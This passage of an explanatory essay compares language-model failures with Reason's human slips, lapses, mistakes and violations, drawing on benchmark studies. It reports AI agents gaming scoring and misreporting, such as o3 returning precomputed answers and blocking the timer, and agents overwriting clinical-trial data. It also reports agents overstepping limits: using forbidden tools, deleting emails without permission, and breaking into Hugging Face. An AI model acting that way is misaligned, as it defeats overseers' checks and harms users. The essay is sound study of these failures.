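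Zhang and colleagues built 1,265 tasks from 488 scenarios like this. The scenarios include appointments, interrupted work, personal rules such as a 50-dollar limit on takeaway orders, and a security check that a programmer has switched off for testing. For 440 scenarios, they also wrote a matched question directly about the fact, such as where the cello is. These questions distinguish a model that can no longer retrieve the fact from one that can retrieve it but doesn't use it.

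GPT-4o answered at least 98 per cent of the direct questions correctly, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. It gave the reminder unprompted over 90 per cent of the time when the conversation held little besides the fact and the trigger, but under 40 per cent of the time at 100,000 tokens. The rate for Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, fell from 96 to 44 per cent even in the version trained to reason at length before answering. The driver in the Welsh bus crash was probably also able to recall the relevant fact if asked but unable to recall it unprompted.

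Reminders were much more reliable when the trigger shared words with the earlier fact. An order for takeaway food repeats words from a personal rule about takeaway orders, whereas "I've arrived" shares none with a fact about a cello. GPT-4o still gave about 90 per cent of the reminders about personal rules at 100,000 tokens.

Something like mental load also affected whether the model gave a reminder. Zhang and colleagues put a competition maths problem between the fact and the trigger, and kept the model's full working in the context window. Qwen3-235B gave about 76 per cent of the reminders after the shortest solutions and about 40 per cent after the longest. Among solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave 47 per cent of reminders when it had solved the problem and 38 per cent when it had not. Zhang and colleagues interpret this difference as reflecting how much spare reasoning capacity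 the model had. The content of the failed solutions might also have interfered in some other way.

### The cost of reminding too often

An assistant could score well on these scenarios by issuing reminders constantly, so Zhang and colleagues included cases where the model should stay silent, such as when the taxi driver has already reminded the user. They also made "overloaded" versions, in which the triggering message contains another request, such as one for a Thai restaurant recommendation. The table gives the percentage of correct responses in conversations of about 2,500 tokens.

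| Model | Reminder due, clean trigger | Reminder due, overloaded trigger | No reminder due |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63 | 22 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73 | 37 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 90 | 65 | 43 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98 | 92 | 44 |

GPT-5.2 at high reasoning almost never missed a reminder, but it also gave one in 56 per cent of the cases where none was needed. A general readiness to remind must explain part of its success, but not all of it, because GPT-5.2 without reasoning raised just as many false alarms and missed far more reminders on overloaded triggers. Reasoning seems to have made the model better at connecting the trigger to the earlier fact, but not at detecting that the matter was closed. The repeated steps in Reason's diaries are a human counterpart to these false alarms.

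Changing the instructions reduced one kind of error but increased another. On a sample of 260 tasks, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that false alarms would carry a heavy penalty. The rate at which it correctly stayed silent rose from 42 to 55 per cent, but the rate at which it gave reminders on overloaded triggers fell from 92 to 57 per cent. When they told GPT-4o to be extremely vigilant, it gave many more of the reminders that were due, but its rate of correct silence fell from 88 to 53 per cent.

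GPT-5.2 also handled length better than GPT-4o. With high reasoning, it still gave 93 per cent of the reminders on clean triggers at 40,000 tokens, so GPT-4o's steep decline may not describe newer systems. Neither Mittal nor Zhang and colleagues tested any Claude or Gemini model, or any OpenAI model later than GPT-5.2, so their results don't cover the current flagship models of all three companies.

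GPT-5.4 still had trouble with prospective memory, however. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) had agents work through a simulated week and decide at each point whether any deferred task was due. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, scored 65.1 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed tasks and actions that were not due.

### Rules lost in compaction

In all of Mittal's tests and most of TriggerBench, the relevant text was still in the context window when the model had to use it. In a long agent session, compaction may remove that text before the model needs it.

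Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this after press reports that an agent had deleted a user's email against instructions. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

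After compaction, the summary still contained the instruction in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The missing instruction therefore explains much of the problem but not all of it. At least one summary had also recast the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, which may have encouraged the agent to delete emails.

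In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether seven models followed rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. None broke a rule while the full history was in the context window, but after compaction replaced the history with a summary, they did so in 30 per cent of trials. To separate the effect of the summary from that of the model acting on it, Chen gave some models summaries that other models had written. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of trials with its own summary and 53 per cent with one by a DeepSeek model. Each pairing had only 15 trials, but the large difference suggests that GLM-5.1 did well mainly because it wrote good summaries.

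After compaction, violations of rules specific to one organisation rose by 50 points, compared with 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, which models tend to follow anyway. Rules in the system message, where a developer puts standing instructions, were preserved when the software did not compact that message. Chen used very short summaries, so ordinary products may lose less.

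Estimates of how often rules survive compaction vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long histories and found that compaction preserved 17 per cent of the rules on average. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that 81 per cent of users' requirements in 44 real coding sessions survived the next compaction.

Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. Wang and colleagues' average includes crude methods, such as keeping only the last five turns, and many of their histories consist of separate conversations joined together. Many of the requirements Salle and colleagues counted describe the program the user wants, and summaries lost only 6 per cent of these. The summaries lost about 36 per cent of the instructions on how to work and 37 per cent of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often work out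 what it is building from the files it has already written, but those files don't record that the user told it not to touch the database.

Newer or larger models vary in how well they preserve instructions when summarizing earlier work. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, and the prompt for each summary included an explicit instruction to keep lasting constraints. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Because each summary drew on the one before, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth.

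These losses did not start the cheating, because the agents that cheated began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context window. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may sometimes cause the loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat that rule in its summary.

### Rules that fade while still in view

Models can follow a rule less reliably in long sessions, even when no software removes it. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 12 models through a scripted session investigating a fault in a web application. Early on, each model read a policy file with eight format rules, three on what to include and five on what to avoid. Later, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against the rules.

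When that request came at turn 5, Mistral Large 3 followed the rule against bullet points in 73 per cent of its reports, compared with 33 per cent at turn 16. It included the required incident number every time. Two of the other three models with rule-by-rule results showed the same pattern, but Google's Gemma 4 showed almost no decline. The amount of text in the context window predicted failure better than the number of turns did.

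Mittal found the opposite, that models kept following bans but became less reliable at producing required endings. Two differences between the experiments might explain this. By turn 16, the model's earlier replies give it many examples of the incident number to copy, whereas Mittal's models had to produce their ending once, with no earlier replies to copy. Bullet points are also the usual format for an incident report, so the ban works against a strong tendency to use them. Neither experiment tested these explanations, and it is too early to conclude that models are generally better at following either bans or requirements.

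### Which failures are lapses

A lapse, in Reason's sense, is a failure of memory while carrying out an adequate plan. Most of the missed reminders in TriggerBench don't fit that definition, because the user never asked for a reminder. A friend who fails to offer a reminder nobody requested has been inattentive, but hasn't forgotten a promise. If the model should have taken on the task and didn't, its plan was inadequate, which makes the failure a mistake.

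Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding an explicit request for a reminder to some scenarios. In short conversations about objects and other changing circumstances, GPT-4.1's score on clean triggers rose from 57 to 100 per cent. The model could already make the connection, so it probably failed earlier because it didn't treat the fact as something to act on.

Compaction fits Reason's definition of a lapse better, at least if we consider the model and its software as one system. The system had the instruction, followed it for a while and lost it before the relevant moment, which Reason would class as a storage failure. The comparison is weaker for the model that acts after compaction, which is more like a nurse who gives the wrong drug because her handover note left out an allergy, not because she forgot it. Reason's man with the unposted letter also recognised his intention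 when he saw the letter, whereas an agent may have no trace of the instruction after compaction unless it survives in a file.

The failures that most resemble forgetting are those in which the instruction was present and the model had clearly taken it up. Some of Mittal's cases don't qualify because the model seems to have misread what the rule covered. The 13 sessions with deletions after a restated instruction are also doubtful, because the agent may have taken "continue" as permission. The experiment with explicit requests gives a clearer example. When asked to give a reminder, GPT-4.1 always did so if the triggering message contained nothing else. If the message also included an unrelated request, it gave the reminder in only 60 per cent of cases, and in 41 per cent when the conversation was 40,000 tokens long.

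## Why do models fail to use knowledge they have stored?

The instructions that models dropped in those experiments were in the context window. Models can also fail to use facts they learned in training, which are stored in their weights.

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason proposes that one principle, **underspecification**, shapes nearly all human slips, lapses and mistakes. An error arises when a mental process lacks something it needs, because the person isn't paying attention, has forgotten something, never learned it or can't see clearly. The mind then defaults to a response that is frequent, familiar and appropriate to the context. That response is usually right, so Reason considers the tendency useful.

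One of Reason's examples is a children's game. Someone asks questions whose answers are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, and then asks what the white of an egg is called. Most people say "yolk", although they surely know that the yolk is the yellow part. The rhymes have prepared them for the word, which is strongly associated with eggs, and the correct term, albumen, is rare.

Reason describes two biases that fit this example. **Similarity bias** means that errors tend to match the prominent features of the problem. **Frequency bias** means that an underspecified process tends to produce a response common in that context.

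This idea may be too easy to apply to language models. Training rewards a model for predicting what usually comes next, so almost any error can look like a default to something common. The idea is more useful if it predicts which facts a model will fail to use and what the model will output instead.

### Separating ignorance from failed recall

We can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model lacked the fact. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three small open-weight models trivia questions and collected six answers to each. They counted a model as knowing the answer if all six were correct and as ignorant if none was, and they set aside the rest. They then repeated the questions the model knew with different text in front. The mildest text was an instruction to be factual and precise, and the harshest was three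 wrong answers to other questions.

The models got 4 to 24 per cent of these questions wrong, depending on the model and the version. The harshest version generally caused the most errors, but a model that sees three wrong answers may just be continuing the pattern. The mildest version is better evidence, and the models still failed on 4 to 12 per cent of its questions. Gemma called a solid with five flat faces a "pentagon" instead of a "pentahedron", which looks like frequency bias because "pentagon" is the more common word. But frequency bias doesn't seem to explain why Llama changed Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, which is surely less familiar.

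Simhi and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9 to 51 per cent of the errors on questions the model knew, compared with 1 to 3 per cent on questions it did not know. Part of the difference comes from how they chose the questions, because a model that normally answers a question correctly has a good chance of doing so again after almost any change of wording. The instruction was also nearly the same as the one that had spoiled other answers.

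A model might also have the right answer and never give it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore defined knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge is then

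K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

and the model fully knows the fact if K = 1. The scores can come from outside or inside the model. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to words. An internal score comes from a probe on the model's activations, the kind of evidence that Google DeepMind's fuller definition of misalignment accepts.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three small models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Every model had a higher internal score for knowledge than its best external score, by 40 per cent on average. On 7 per cent of the questions, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones.

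One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and "Volvo" about 1 per cent, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every BMW answer.

The probe is itself trained, so it might have learned to recognise plausible answers without drawing on the model's knowledge of the fact. Gekhman and colleagues argue that ranking all candidate answers to one question is much more likely to reflect knowledge than judging single statements. That argument is weaker in the bus example, because the question contains the word "Volvo".

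### Recall in larger models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded and knew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model **encodes** a fact if it can produce the fact after reading the article's text up to where the fact appears, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. A model **knows** a fact if it can answer four questions about it without the article. Two follow the order of the original text, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. For each question, more than half of the model's gradable answers had to be correct.

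The strongest models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they answered directly, and still failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent when they worked through intermediate text first, which is called thinking here.

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes one of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four, so a slightly unreliable memory would produce some gap between the number of facts encoded and the number known. The difference between rare and popular facts is more informative. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5 per cent from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 63 per cent of the rare ones and 85 per cent of the popular ones.

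Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of the encoded facts on direct questions and 74 per cent on reversed ones. But when models could choose the answer from a list, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones.

These results fit Reason's principle fairly well, since recall works best for facts and word orders that were common in training. But the results concern which facts a model fails to recall, whereas frequency bias concerns what it says instead. The example of the bus that became a BMW is closer to what Reason meant.

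The three definitions of knowing can give different results for that bus. Simhi and colleagues would count Gemma as ignorant if none of six answers was correct, while Gekhman and colleagues count it as fully knowing the fact. Calderon and colleagues would say the model encodes the fact if it gives the maker's name when prompted with an article about the bus, but knows the fact only if it can also answer without the article. Any estimate of how often models fail to use what they know therefore depends on the definition.

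Gekhman and colleagues and Calderon and colleagues both compare these failures to having a word on the tip of the tongue, which Reason classes as a retrieval failure. The comparison fits the way the facts are recovered. Thinking let models designed for it recover 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, much as a person can recover a name by searching for it. Choosing the answer from a list is similar to hearing the missing word on television and recognising it.

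A person with a word on the tip of the tongue knows that something is missing, but a model may give a wrong answer. Calderon and colleagues note that to know when to think, a model would need to recognise when direct recall is not enough.

### Familiar riddles with the trick removed

The trivia questions were directly about the missing fact, but the patient on warfarin asked only about her back, so the model had to raise the drug interaction unprompted. Altered riddles are a little closer to her case, because the question doesn't point to the detail that matters and its form suggests a different answer.

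In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In their version of this one, the cowboy rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

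Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each original and altered riddle ten times with thinking off. They solved 85 per cent of the original riddles but only 51 per cent of the altered ones. In about nine out of ten errors on the altered riddles, the model used a trick where a literal answer would do. Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted best, while the other eight each used a trick in more than a third of their answers to altered riddles.

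A hundred adults showed the opposite pattern, solving about half of the original riddles and 80 per cent of the altered ones. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people adapt their reasoning to the content more flexibly than models do. But the study excluded answers from anyone who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no memorised solution to mislead them. The models had evidently seen many of the riddles, since they could continue up to 43 per cent of them almost word for word when given the first 40 per cent of the text. A fairer comparison would use people who knew the originals as well as the Welsh bus driver knew his route.

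The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes similar failures on altered logic puzzles, including examples that the statistician Colin Fraser had posted online.

Models that accept images can make a similar error. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal in length. Fascendini and colleagues describe a test by Tomer Ullman in which the lines actually differed in length, but models still reported an illusion.

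### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026 a simpler question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 42 said "walk" when asked once.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to salience bias, in which the stated distance influences the model's answer more than the unstated need for the car. This is close to Reason's similarity bias. According to one of the paper's sample answers, the only reason to drive would be difficulty with walking.

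The models had almost certainly stored the fact that a car wash needs a car. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several conditions. Given only the question, the model never answered correctly. With details about the car and where it was parked, it was right 30 per cent of the time. When the prompt made it state its task before answering, it was right 85 per cent of the time. Stating the task gave the model no new facts about the car, so it must already have had the knowledge it needed.

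A correct answer doesn't prove that a model took the car into account, however. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model with a general preference for driving would also pass. They therefore measured how seven open-weight models responded as the distance rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Their score was

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model favours walking. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where distance is a good reason to walk or drive. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, the two curves had nearly the same shape, and the car wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount:

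s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is a negative number. In six of the seven models, the preference for walking short distances outweighed δ, and they did not switch to driving until the distance was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, gpt-oss-120b, answered correctly because it had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

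The need for the car therefore seems to have influenced the answer, but not enough to determine it. Part of δ might come merely from the word "car" making "drive" more likely. The ibuprofen recommendation may have a similar explanation. A sore back strongly suggests a common painkiller, and the mention of warfarin may have had too little effect to change the answer.

### How newer models do

Li and colleagues also tested ten models, in versions available in July 2026, on 100 pairs of everyday choices. In each pair, a small change removed an unstated constraint. In one pair, the change was from a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. The table shows how often some of the models, and the people who rated the questions, chose the option that the constraint would require.

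| Respondent | When the constraint applied (ideal: 100%) | When it did not apply (ideal: 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 |

The strongest models rarely missed a constraint but fairly often applied one that was absent. They still had difficulty with questions like the car wash, where an object had to be at the destination, and only 47 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers to these were correct. The human figures are somewhat too high because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the questions. Models released since may do better, partly because the car wash question is now famous and may appear in their training data.

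Asking four of the models to think step by step barely changed how well they distinguished the two versions. They were also told, in another instruction, to imagine that the most salient resource or place in the question was unavailable. With that instruction, DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason before answering, applied a constraint that the question had removed 31 percentage points more often.

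### One riddle, three classifications

If a model reads that the cowboy left on Monday but answers that his horse's name is Sunday, the error could be a slip, a mistake or a lapse.

If a model's wrong answer to an altered riddle is a slip, it is a strong habit intrusion, in which a familiar sequence displaces the intended one. The model has learned the old answer along with the old riddle, and the altered detail does not stop it from giving that answer. If this explanation is right, models should fail most often on riddles they have memorised well, and they should usually give the old answer. The memorisation result supports the first of these predictions.

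The error could instead be a mistake in which the model misapplies a good rule. Looking for a trick is a sensible approach to most riddles, but here the model misses the evidence that the approach doesn't apply, like the doctor who misses meningitis during a flu epidemic. Fascendini and colleagues give a similar explanation. If it is right, models will also invent tricks for new questions that sound like riddles but have no famous original. Testing the models on such questions would help to distinguish this explanation from the previous one. The finding that nine in ten errors involved a trick fits both, because it counts old answers and newly invented ones together.

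A retrieval lapse is less likely because the altered riddle already contains the word "Monday", so the model has little to recall. In a retrieval lapse, the model would know that Monday follows Sunday but fail to recall it while answering. It would answer correctly when asked about the days directly, and a hint about the days would help more than a warning that the riddle had changed. The car wash question is a better candidate because it never mentions that the car must be at the car wash, although Li and colleagues' curves suggest that this fact wasn't entirely absent from the model's processing.

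Thinking might correct the answer in all three cases. It could interrupt a habit, lead the model to reconsider a rule or help it recall a fact. So an improvement with thinking would not show which type of error had occurred.

### Where planning and execution run together

A person who meant to answer the riddle literally but blurted out the familiar solution made a slip, while a person who decided to look for a trick made a mistake. To tell a slip from a mistake, an investigator needs to know what the person planned, which people can sometimes report.

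A language model that answers without thinking has no obvious boundary between planning an answer and giving it, because it produces each piece of text by the same kind of computation. Its activations may contain something like a plan, but we can't see it from the answer alone. Fascendini and colleagues asked for a one-sentence explanation with each answer, but an explanation written after the answer is not a plan for producing it.

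One could describe the car wash curves as showing a slip, in which the model intended to allow for the car but its habit of recommending a short walk took over, or a mistake, in which it followed a rule that gave too much weight to distance. Both descriptions fit the same sum of a distance preference and δ. Li and colleagues measured only behaviour, so research on activations might still reveal separate stages.

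The distinction between ignorance and failed recall is easier to preserve because it doesn't require a plan. An investigator can ask for the fact in another way and see whether the model produces it. This would separate knowledge-based mistakes from the other types, even if the investigator couldn't tell a slip from a misapplied rule.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that text can serve as a provisional plan. The error looks like a slip if the model writes that the car must be at the car wash but then answers that the person should walk, and like a mistake if it considers only the distance.

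*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) provides a small example of how a model can state a relevant fact without giving the answer that follows from it. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the instructions that had helped in Jo's experiment. The model answered correctly in all 100 trials when it had only those instructions, but did much worse when they were part of a longer prompt of the kind used in commercial products. With one such prompt, an automatic check found that 7 of 20 answers identified the need for the car and 6 recommended driving, but only 2 did both.

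In five answers, the model apparently stated the relevant fact without clearly recommending driving. The check searched for set phrases, so it may have misclassified some of these answers. If the model recommended walking and mentioned the car only afterwards, the remark was not part of a plan, and the answer is more like that of a person who notices an error just after making it.

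## When an AI breaks a rule it can state, is that a violation?

In most of the failures described so far, the model seems to have overlooked a fact or misapplied an instruction. In other cases, an AI agent can state the rule but breaks it anyway. If a person did that without meaning harm, Reason would call it a violation.

### Reason's kinds of violation

Reason sorts violations by why people commit them. His 1995 paper lists three kinds, illustrated here with invented examples:

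- In a **routine violation**, someone cuts corners whenever the opportunity arises. A nurse skips the second check of a patient's identity on every round.
- In an **optimising violation**, someone pursues a personal goal that has little to do with the task, such as excitement or relief from boredom. A driver speeds because he enjoys it.
- In a **necessary** or **situational violation**, breaking the rule seems to be the only way to get the job done. A nurse gives a drug without the required second signature because she is alone on the ward.

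Elsewhere Reason adds **exceptional violations**, one-off breaches in unusual circumstances. The man who jumped into the inspection pit after his colleague probably committed one, if his act was a violation at all.

None of these people wants to hurt anyone, and that separates them from saboteurs.

### What drivers admit to

If errors and violations have different causes, people who commit many errors should not always commit many violations too. In 1990 Reason and colleagues published a survey that tested this by asking 520 drivers how often they did each of 50 things on the road, from absent-minded errors to speeding. *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* (de Winter, Dodou and Stanton, 2015) reports that Reason's team then used principal component analysis, which groups answers that tend to rise and fall together. Violations formed one group, and errors formed two others, one of dangerous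 errors and one of mostly harmless lapses.

Violations became less common with age, but errors did not. Men reported more violations and fewer harmless lapses than women, although Reason's team acknowledged that the women might just have been more honest.

*Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement* (Parker, Reason and colleagues, 1995), a later survey of more than 1,600 drivers, found the same three types. *Aberrant driving behaviour* (1995), a survey of 135 drivers in Western Australia, also found three groups, but with general errors in place of lapses. Errors and violations therefore seem easier to tell apart than lapses and other errors. But drivers who report many violations also tend to report many errors, perhaps partly because they drive more.

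Drivers' violations and errors are both only weakly linked to accidents. De Winter and colleagues combined 67 samples, covering over 57,000 drivers, and found that reported accidents had a correlation of .13 with violations and .09 with errors. Even the higher figure accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in reported accidents. The correlations are low partly because accidents are rare. In a simulation where drivers averaged half an accident each, even a perfect measure of their risk correlated only .58 with their accidents.

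Critics object that drivers report both their own behaviour and their own accidents, so the way each person tends to answer questions could produce the correlation. *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor*, a re-analysis of the published studies, concludes that the true effect for violations is probably very close to zero. The objection is weaker against another finding, that drivers' speed, as recorded by instruments, correlated .24 with violations and −.08 with errors. There is therefore better evidence that errors and violations are different behaviours than that either predicts accidents.

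Police records show why it matters to separate errors from violations. Speeding offences fall with age, as violations do in the surveys, but offences at signs and signals stay roughly constant after the age of 30. De Winter and colleagues suggest that older drivers often commit sign and signal offences unintentionally, because their eyesight and attention have declined. The police record the same offence whether a driver ran a red light to save time or never saw it. Counting the rules an AI system breaks likewise doesn't separate violations from errors.

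### Cheating on programming tasks

METR is a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that cheated on programming and AI research tasks. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. In one case, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program. o3's code looked up the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and kept the system from timing the program properly.

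After o3 produced this plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. If those answers were sincere, the cheating on those tasks was closer to a mistake than a violation, because o3 had misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

A model that says afterwards that it didn't follow the user's wishes may not have considered them while planning. However, o3 also described the shortcut in its code comments, and the private reasoning that OpenAI let METR check was very similar to those comments. This suggests that o3 didn't take the shortcut by accident, whatever it thought of the user's wishes.

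Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference in METR's tests on one task. METR ran the task 20 times with each of several added instructions, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. In a version that presented the work as helping scientists, with real-world consequences, it cheated in 14 of 20 runs. If o3 had forgotten what the user wanted, an explicit instruction should have helped more. METR acknowledges that the scenarios were somewhat contrived and that o3 could probably detect this.

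METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, possibly because o3 could see exactly how the scoring worked. People who attempted METR's tasks earned more for better scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

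METR excluded one task from this analysis. The task allowed only certain programming operations, and models often used forbidden ones. The investigators couldn't tell whether the models had forgotten the instruction or were breaking it to score higher.

### Targets that honest work would miss

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on simulated professional work. Each of its 40 scenarios gives the agent a role, some rules and a performance target that creates an incentive to break them. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 in its records qualify. MiniMax-M2.7 noted that the other 25 had test results above the limit, decided, without evidence, that these might be data entry errors, and overwrote the results.

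Every scenario has two versions. One tells the agent to make sure it reaches the target, while the other only mentions what depends on reaching it. Four AI models judged each run, and a run counted as a violation if their median score indicated an intentional breach. Li, Fung and colleagues also checked how often a model called its own violations unethical when it judged them in a separate session. The table gives results for some of the 12 models in the latest version of the study.

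| Model | Runs with a violation (%) | Violations the model later judged unethical (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | none to judge |
| GPT-5.5 | 21 | 82 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 61 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 29 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 89 |
| Grok 4.20 | 63 | 94 |

The agents often broke the rules even when they were not told to reach the target. Across all the models, 189 pairs of runs contained at least one violation. The agent broke the rules both with and without that instruction in 109 of these pairs, only with it in 50, and only without it in 30.

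Li, Fung and colleagues say that these agents understand the rules and choose to break them. The models' later judgements only weakly support that, because they show that the models had the knowledge, but not that they were using it when they acted. Asking a model about ethics prompts it to consider the ethics. The Welsh bus driver would also have agreed afterwards that nobody should take a double-decker under a low bridge.

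Li, Fung and colleagues offer several possible explanations for why agents sometimes broke rules only in the version without an order, and some of these describe errors rather than violations. One is that the agent took its job to be fixing the figures instead of reporting them, which Reason would class as a mistake. Another is that the agent's focus on the target kept it from retrieving the relevant rule, which he would class as a lapse. The AI judges were supposed to count only intentional breaches, but no person checked their scores.

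### A forbidden tool that works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) made the rule clearer to the agent. Its scenarios offer an agent two tools for the same job, and the instructions name one as unsafe and describe the damage it would do. The permitted tool always fails, with a message explaining that the agent is not at fault. The agent then receives up to 12 increasingly insistent messages about, for example, a deadline, financial losses or its own replacement.

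Across 12 models from 2025 or earlier, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6 per cent of scenarios before any of these messages arrived and in 46.9 per cent by the end. The final rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for o3 to 79 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the tool, they answered "no" more than 99 per cent of the time.

Part of the increase may come from having more chances to break the rule, because a run with all 12 messages lasts much longer than a run with none. But pressure probably also matters, because some models committed over 90 per cent of their violations immediately after a new message, without first trying the permitted tool again.

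The name of the forbidden tool also had a large effect. When Sehwag and colleagues gave it a harmless-sounding name, the average rate rose from 46.9 to 64.2 per cent, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. The instructions still forbade the tool by its new name. If models recalled the rule each time and chose to break it, the name should have mattered less. An alarming name may remind models of the rule when they are about to use the tool, just as shared words helped models recall the relevant fact in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Some of these apparent violations may therefore be lapses.

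Other rule breaks are clearly deliberate. Models often explained why they were using the prohibited tool, and the most common explanation was that they needed it to complete the task. Many also cited the pressure they were under. People who commit what Reason calls a necessary violation give much the same explanations.

### Ability and willingness

To repeat the driver survey with AI systems, a researcher would give many models some tasks that make lapses likely and others that reward breaking rules. If the models with the most lapses were not the ones that broke rules most often, the distinction would hold for AI too. Neither of these two benchmarks measured lapses separately, so they cannot show whether errors and violations are distinct in AI.

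De Winter and colleagues compare the difference between errors and violations to the difference between what a driver can do and what a driver is willing to do. Comparisons between models hint that lack of ability is not the main reason they break rules. If it were, more capable models should break fewer. Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general ability and its safety score. Li, Fung and colleagues compared older and newer models from nine product families and found that the newer model broke rules less often in five and more often in four. GPT-5.1 broke rules in 6 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in 21 per cent.

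The samples are small, and a general measure of ability may be a poor guide to how well a model keeps a rule in mind. How often models break rules also depends heavily on the setting. Models manipulated data in 67 per cent of runs when preparing a journal submission, compared with 4.5 per cent when doing a similar analysis for a research grant. o3 had the lowest rate of any model in Sehwag and colleagues' tests but cheated in every run of one METR task, so a model may not have one general level of willingness to break rules.

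### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

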